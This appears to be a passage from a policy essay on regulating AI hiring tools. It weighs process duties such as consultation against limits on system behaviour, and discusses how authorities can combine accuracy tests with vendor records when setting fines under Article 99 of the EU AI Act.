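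The two kinds of work also do not always compete. Consultation may be the quickest way for the vendor to learn that the tool marks down people who took time off to care for a relative, a problem it can then test for and correct. If so, a strict limit on results makes consultation more valuable to the vendor. Crowding out is most likely where people want the process for its own sake but it does little to improve the measured results.

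So far, these laws mostly have the opposite imbalance, emphasising process more than system behaviour. The first harmonised standard under the AI Act covers management, the state laws are built around published frameworks, and New York City requires employers to measure a property but not to achieve any particular level of it. The objection is a good reason to enforce process duties with evidence suited to them, but a much weaker reason to avoid setting limits on how systems behave.

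The AI Act already lets authorities use both kinds of evidence in the same case. When an authority sets a fine under Article 99, it must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. It can therefore use a test of the screening tool to establish that the tool's accuracy is below the stated level, and use the vendor's records and staff testimony to help set the size of the fine.
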